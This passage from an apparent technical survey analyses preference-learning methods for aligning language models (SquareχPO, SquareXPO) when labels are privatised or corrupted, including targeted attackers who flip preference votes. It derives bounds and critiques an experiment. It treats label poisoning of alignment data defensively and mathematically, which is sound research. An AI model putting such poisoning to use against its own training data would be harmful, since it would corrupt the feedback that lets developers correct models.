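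Two earlier analyses, by Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan and by Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, covered central privacy for rewards linear in d features. They used a weaker definition of privacy, which allows a slack of δ₀ in the probabilities. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, privacy adds a term of order (d log(1/δ₀))^(1/4)/√(nε) to those bounds, compared with √d/√(nε) for SquareχPO. With d = 100 and δ₀ = 10⁻⁶, the numerators are about 6 and 10. The SquareχPO bound is weaker in this case, but it holds under the stricter definition and for general policy classes.

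Zhou and colleagues clip their predictions, which bounds log loss as well as square loss, so the exponential mechanism works with either. They credit the boundedness of square loss for making the mechanism work, and contrast it with log loss. With z between −2Rmax and 2Rmax, the log loss on a record lies between log(1 + e^(−2Rmax)) and log(1 + e^(2Rmax)). These bounds differ by exactly 2Rmax, so replacing one record changes the total by at most 2Rmax. Drawing a policy with probability proportional to exp(−ε L_log(π)/(4Rmax)), where L_log is the total log loss, is therefore just as private as using square loss.

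Combining this with the Hellinger proof gives

E[H²(p, q)] ≤ (2 + 4Rmax/ε) log(|Π|/δ)/n.

In the same units, the square-loss result is E[(p − q)²] ≤ (4 + 4/ε) log(|Π|/δ)/n. At ε = 0.5, the square-loss constant is 12, while the log-loss constant is 10 at Rmax = 1 and 42 at Rmax = 5, so square loss has the better bound on probabilities at Rmax = 5. But the learner here works with true labels, and log loss keeps its clean-data advantage when converting probabilities to rewards. For a million policies, a million records, Rmax = 5 and ε = 0.5, the sharper inequalities for the sigmoid bound the root-mean-square reward error by about 1.8 under log loss and 10.7 under square loss. These bounds are calculated from the earlier inequalities, not taken from a published theorem, but they show that central privacy does not require square loss.

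With either loss, the mechanism has to evaluate every policy in the class, which is impossible when the class contains every possible setting of a neural network's weights. Zhou and colleagues present their version as a theoretical benchmark. It is practical for a short list, such as 20 finished checkpoints that a developer wants to choose between using 10,000 sensitive comparisons. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the average square loss of the chosen checkpoint is within 0.01 of the lowest among the 20. The checkpoints must come from other data or from private training, because the mechanism protects only the comparisons used to choose between them.

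## Labels corrupted at an unknown rate

Some labels are wrong for reasons that a developer can neither control nor measure, such as annotators misreading responses, software swapping the two options, or an attacker submitting false votes. The main guarantees for general policy classes in this setting use square loss. A similar proof works for log loss if it is clipped to make it bounded, although the usual explanation for using square loss is that it is bounded and log loss is not.

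### Huber corruption

In a model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each label independently has probability α of coming from a bad source. On a pair with true preference probability q, the observed label is 1 with probability

q̄ = (1 − α)q + αb,

where b is the probability that the bad source reports 1. It can take any value from 0 to 1 and can differ from pair to pair. The prompts and responses are uncorrupted.

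If q = 0.8 and α = 0.1, then q̄ can lie anywhere between 0.72 and 0.82. Even a developer who knows that α = 0.1 and observes 0.75 on a pair can conclude only that q is between 0.72 and 0.83. More labels don't narrow this range. Randomised response is easier to undo because it pulls every preference towards 1/2 by the same known factor, which c(ε) reverses. Huber corruption moves each preference by an unknown amount in an unknown direction, so no factor can correct it.

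Random flipping at rate f is the special case of Huber corruption with α = f and b = 1 − q. A guarantee for Huber corruption therefore also applies when a developer knows that some labels are flipped but not how many. α must be below 1/2, because at α = 1/2 a bad source can make a pair with q = 1 indistinguishable from a pair with q = 0.

### What earlier methods could guarantee

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) combines DPO with the debiased log loss and requires a known flip rate. According to Zhou and colleagues, its bound for linear models shrinks like n^(−1/4) and requires the data to cover every policy, and its bound for general policy classes does not go to zero. When the flip rate is known, SquareχPO has a bound of order 1/√n and requires coverage of the comparator only. Halving the bound takes four times as many labels with SquareχPO, compared with 16 times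 as many for the earlier linear-model bound.

That comparison concerns a known flip rate, so it does not test robustness to unknown corruption. For Huber corruption, Zhou and colleagues describe SquareχPO as the first alignment method with a meaningful guarantee for general policy classes. Without privacy noise, their bound is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ e^(2Rmax) · (Vmax/Rmax) · √C · ( √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √α ).

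The √α term is a bias that collecting more labels does not remove. Weng and colleagues later replaced √α with α in the bound for the same algorithm.

### From √α to α

The improvement comes from one step in the least-squares proof. With labels coded as ±1, let g be the mean of the corrupted label on a pair and h* the mean of the clean one. The bad source contributes a share α of the labels, so g and h* differ by at most 2α. The expected excess loss of a predictor h is then

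(h − h*)² − 2(h − h*)(g − h*) ≥ (h − h*)² − 4α|h − h*|.

On clean data, only the squared term appears. The extra term is the most by which corruption can improve a wrong predictor's apparent fit.

Zhou and colleagues bound this term by a constant times α, because |h − h*| is never more than 2. With the constants from the clean proof, the mean squared error of the least-squares predictor ĥ is then at most

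M(ĥ) ≤ 16α + 46 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

But the extra term is large only for predictors with large errors, which also have a large squared term. Since (|h − h*| − 4α)² cannot be negative,

4α|h − h*| ≤ (h − h*)²/2 + 8α².

Half of the squared term therefore absorbs the effect of corruption, except for 8α². The expected excess loss is at least M(h)/2 − 8α², and Freedman's inequality with λ = 1/46 uses up another quarter of M(h). The result is

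M(ĥ) ≤ 32α² + 184 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

For example, if α = 0.01 and a predictor is wrong by 0.1 on every pair, its errors raise its expected loss by 0.01, and corruption can lower its loss relative to h* by at most 0.004. With enough data, least squares will reject it.

Weng and colleagues reach the same rate by applying the misspecified least-squares lemma with a misfit of 2α. Zhou and colleagues had written in 2025 that they expected such an improvement.

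With constants set to one and 1% of labels corrupted, the bias in the policy bound falls from 0.1 in the 2025 bound to 0.01 in the improved one. For a million policies and δ = 0.05, the 2025 bias exceeds the statistical error beyond about 1,700 labels. The improved bias exceeds it only beyond about 168,000, so the improved bound justifies collecting far more data.

The constants still limit how much corruption the bound can tolerate. With unlimited data, the least-squares predictor is within 2α of g on average and g is within 2α of h*, so the root-mean-square error in probability is at most 2α. With Rmax = 1, Vmax = 2 and C = 4, even the sharper inequalities for the sigmoid and the unclipped reward allow a gap of up to 0.65 at 1% corruption and 0.065 at 0.1%, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. With Rmax = 5 and Vmax = 10, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,500 is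 corrupted.

### Choosing β without knowing α

Weng and colleagues' claim that SquareχPO does not require knowing the corruption level is true of its loss, which contains no α. But the theorem assumes a suitable regularisation strength β, and the best β is proportional to the total reward error, including the part due to corruption.

A developer who tunes β for clean data will set it too low, and the mistake gets worse with more data because the clean-data β shrinks like 1/√n. If corruption makes the error ten times as large as the developer assumed, the β chosen for the smaller error gives a policy bound about 3.4 times what the best β would give. If trusted comparisons exist, choosing β by performance on them would avoid the need to estimate α.

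### Why no method can remove the bias

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a and b, and a fraction α = 0.01 of labels are corrupt. Annotators prefer a with probability either 0.505 or 0.495. If the corrupt labels favour a with probability 0.005 in the first case and 0.995 in the second, the observed probability is 0.5 in both. The data then have the same distribution in both cases, so in at least one of them the learner picks the worse response at least half the time. The responses differ in reward by 0.02, so the average loss in that case is at least 0.01, which equals α.

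Weng and colleagues derive the general statement from lower bounds that Zhou and Zhang proved in 2024 for mean estimation and bandits. These lower bounds match the dependence on α, c(ε) and n, but not the factor containing e^(2Rmax), Vmax and C. A better method or proof might reduce that factor.

### Corruption before or after privatising

A label can be affected by both corruption and privacy noise, and the order matters. Corruption comes first if an annotator misreads an answer and a device then applies randomised response to the label. Zhou and colleagues call this order CTL (corruption, then local privacy). Corruption comes second if an attacker bypasses the device and submits a chosen label directly, which they call LTC (local privacy, then corruption).

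SquareχPO multiplies every observed label by c(ε), which is 4.08 at ε = 0.5. When corruption comes first, this rescaling undoes the privacy noise and leaves the original bias of at most 2α. When corruption comes last, the label from the bad source was never privatised, but the learner rescales it anyway. A false vote of −1 then counts as −4.08, and the bias can reach almost (c(ε) + 1)α, or about 5.1α. The bias terms at 1% corruption, with constants set to one, are:

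| Setting | 2025 bound | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption before privatising, any ε | √α = 0.10 | α = 0.01 |
| Corruption after privatising, ε = 0.5 | √(c(ε)α) = 0.20 | c(ε)α = 0.041 |
| Corruption after privatising, ε = 0.1 | √(c(ε)α) = 0.45 | c(ε)α = 0.20 |

The statistical term contains c(ε) in both orders. The learner doesn't need to know which order applies. If corruption happens at both stages, the two biases add.

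The example with two responses shows why c(ε)α is unavoidable. At ε = 0.5, randomised response turns preferences of 0.52 and 0.48 into about 0.505 and 0.495, and an attacker can then make these look the same by corrupting 1% of the labels. If corruption comes first, the same number of corrupted labels can hide a gap only about a quarter as large, and privatising the labels afterwards does not enlarge it. A developer who uses randomised response therefore has good reason to protect the labels after they are randomised as well as before.

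Under central privacy, any corruption happens before the private algorithm runs, so this case behaves like the first order. The 2025 theorem adds √α to the clean bias-free bound, which keeps its factor 1 + 1/√ε. Weng and colleagues do not cover central privacy, but splitting the extra term in the same way reduces √α to α there too.

For cyclic preferences, Zhou and colleagues add √(α log(|Π|/δ)) to the statistical error, again replacing α with c(ε)α if corruption comes last. With a million policies and 1% corruption, this term is 0.41 before the coverage factor. The corrupted labels affect the bound only through the least-squares fit of the preference function. The improved lemma also applies to this fit, and using it in the same proof would reduce the term from 0.41 to about 0.04.

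### SquareXPO

For online learning, Weng and colleagues combine XPO's exploration term with the rescaled square loss and call the method SquareXPO. After T rounds, with corruption before privatising, the gap in regularised reward is of order

(Vmax + Rmax) e^(2Rmax) log T · √C_cov · ( c(ε)√(log(|Π|T/δ)/T) + α ).

When labels are corrupted after being privatised, c(ε)α replaces α. The paper presents this as the first online guarantee for labels that are both private and corrupted. The exploration strength γ in the proof depends on α, so tuning γ raises the same problem as tuning β does offline.

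The printed objective has a mistaken minus sign in front of the square loss, probably carried over from PrivXPO, where the corresponding symbol stands for a log-likelihood, which a learner should maximise. With no exploration and one clean label of +1, the printed objective is −(h − 1)², which is smallest at h = −1, the opposite of the label.

The corruption term in Weng and colleagues' faster rates for regularised reward also needs correcting. They print it as order α²/(βT), which would vanish with more data. Their lemma gives a total squared error of order Tα² over T rounds, so the term should be α²/β. At α = 0.01 and β = 0.1 this is 0.001, before the factors for coverage or exploration.

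### Whether log loss fails because it is unbounded

Zhou et al. and Weng et al. both prefer square loss for corrupted labels because log loss is unbounded. However, Weng et al. do not claim that a guarantee for log loss is impossible.

The clipping in χPO already bounds log loss. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies the same idea to items that each have several noisy labels. It keeps every prediction between ε_p and 1 − ε_p, which bounds its corrected log loss and gives a guarantee on the clean log loss. Its noise model is not Huber corruption, but the result shows that log loss can tolerate bad labels when predictions are kept away from 0 and 1.

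One can compare the biases of the two losses with unlimited data. The calculations that follow are not published theorems. Corruption changes the label probability by at most α, so the square-loss fit has a root-mean-square error in probability of at most 2α. For log loss, the fitted predictor p̂ satisfies

2E[(q̄ − p̂)²] ≤ E[KL(q̄ ‖ p̂)] ≤ E[KL(q̄ ‖ q)] ≤ α²/σ′(Rmax).

The first inequality is Pinsker's, the second holds because p̂ minimises the expected log loss over a class that contains q, and the third bounds KL by the χ² divergence. The error in probability is therefore at most

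α(1 + 1/√(2σ′(Rmax))),

which is 2.6α at Rmax = 1 and 9.7α at Rmax = 5. Square loss has the smaller bound, by a wide margin when Rmax is large.

Square loss's advantage nearly disappears after conversion to rewards when Rmax is large, because log loss controls the Hellinger distance and so its bound loosens less where the sigmoid is flat. With the sharper inequalities, the bounds on reward error are about 13α for square loss and 23α for log loss at Rmax = 1, and about 1,500α and 1,600α at Rmax = 5.

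These figures ignore sampling error, so they prove nothing about a finite dataset. For clipped predictions, however, the split that improved the square-loss bound also works for log loss. Let z be the predicted reward difference, z* the true one, and s = σ′(2Rmax) the smallest slope within the clipping range. The expected excess log loss on a pair is

KL(q ‖ p) − (q̄ − q)(z − z*) ≥ (s/2)(z − z*)² − α|z − z*| ≥ (s/4)(z − z*)² − α²/s.

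On a single record, the excess log loss is never larger than |z − z*| in size. Its second moment is therefore at most E[(z − z*)²], as Freedman's inequality requires. After a union bound over Π, the log-loss policy satisfies

E[(z − z*)²] ≤ (8α² + 46 log(|Π|/δ)/n)/σ′(2Rmax)².

Converting the square-loss bound above to rewards with the mean value theorem gives the same right-hand side, including the constants. Under Huber corruption, boundedness therefore gives square loss no advantage over the clipped log loss in χPO. Without clipping, as in DPO, s would be σ′(Vmax), and the same argument would give a far weaker bound.

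### Where square loss has the smaller bias

The two losses can perform differently even when their upper bounds are equal. In the earlier example, the one unknown parameter θ has a true value of 1, and the reward difference is θ for half the pairs and 4θ for the other half. If a bad source replaces 1% of the labels with votes for the weaker response, the estimate of θ from unlimited data is 0.913 with log loss and 0.950 with square loss.

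When some labels are false, square loss does better than log loss because the false labels distort lopsided pairs most. On those pairs, clean labels favour the weaker response in only 1.8% of comparisons, so making 1% of labels false increases that share by more than half. Log loss gives these pairs full weight, while square loss gives them very little. This low weight wastes information when the labels are clean, but it also limits the error that false labels cause.

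The better loss depends on the number of labels. In this example, square loss has more sampling error but less bias than log loss. At 1% corruption, square loss has the lower mean squared error once there are more than roughly 800 labels. At 0.1% corruption, the threshold is nearly 60,000.

If no reward difference exceeds 1, both losses weight all pairs almost equally and have similar biases. If half the pairs have a reward difference of θ/4 and the other half have a difference of θ, the bias is about 4.1α for log loss and 4.2α for square loss.

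### Attackers who choose their targets

Under Huber corruption, every label has the same probability α of being bad. A real attacker would more likely target one topic or one kind of response. Suppose annotators prefer one response with probability 0.95 on 1% of pairs, and an attacker reverses every label on those pairs. A flexible policy fitted by either loss will learn a probability of 0.05 for that response. Its root-mean-square error over all pairs is 0.09, whereas Huber corruption at the same overall rate allows at most 0.02 under square loss.

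In this setting, the error can again be of order √α, as the example shows. The 2025 proof requires only that the average corruption rate be α, so its √α bound still holds. The improved proof requires the rate to be at most α on every pair.

Switching between square loss and log loss does not solve the problem. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) studies classes of predictors whose best member is close to the truth only on average, as happens when corruption is concentrated on some inputs. In this setting, neither loss guarantees an error proportional to the average misfit. For log loss, the paper proves an error bound that grows like the square root of that misfit, under an extra condition on predictions near 0 and 1.

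Weng and colleagues show that their online bound still holds if an attacker adapts the bad source in each round to everything that happened in earlier rounds, though chance determines which labels are replaced. For general policy classes, they leave open the case of a stronger attacker who can inspect the clean labels before deciding which ones to change.

For linear models, Zhou, Wu and Orabona allow a stronger form of corruption than Huber's. When labels are corrupted after they are privatised, the bias term is c(ε)√α, which is 0.41 at ε = 0.5 and 1% corruption, compared with 0.041 in the improved Huber bound. Mandal and colleagues (2024) also study linear models and let the attacker change prompts and responses as well as labels, but they fit a separate reward model instead of training the policy directly.

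### What the SquareχPO experiment tested

In the small financial-advice experiment, with ε = 0.5 and 10% corruption, SquareχPO's lead over χPO was small enough to be chance. The published table gives win rates as percentages, such as 67.0, but lists their spreads over seeds as 0.02 to 0.05. These spreads must be fractions, meaning 2 to 5 percentage points, because changing the result on one of the about 170 test prompts moves a win rate by 0.6 points.

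The corruption was also milder than the theory allows. The clean label always favoured the low-risk option, and Zhou and colleagues corrupted each label by setting it to the wrong answer with probability 10%, regardless of the pair. Together with the privacy flips, this amounts to random flipping at a single rate, 40.2% when corruption came first and 44.0% when it came last. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a flip rate somewhat higher than the 37.8% that SquareχPO assumes, rather than the effect of an adversary.

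SquareχPO also rescaled the labels by c(ε), while χPO, as described, used its original log loss with no correction for privacy. Any real difference between the methods could therefore come from the correction rather than the loss. A cleaner test would compare SquareχPO with the flipped-label log loss on the same corrupted data.

The evidence that the order matters is stronger. When corruption came last, the win rate was 7.0 points lower for SquareχPO and 4.4 points lower for χPO. The flip rates predict a drop, since labels flipped 40.2% of the time carry about 2.6 times as much information as labels flipped 44.0% of the time.
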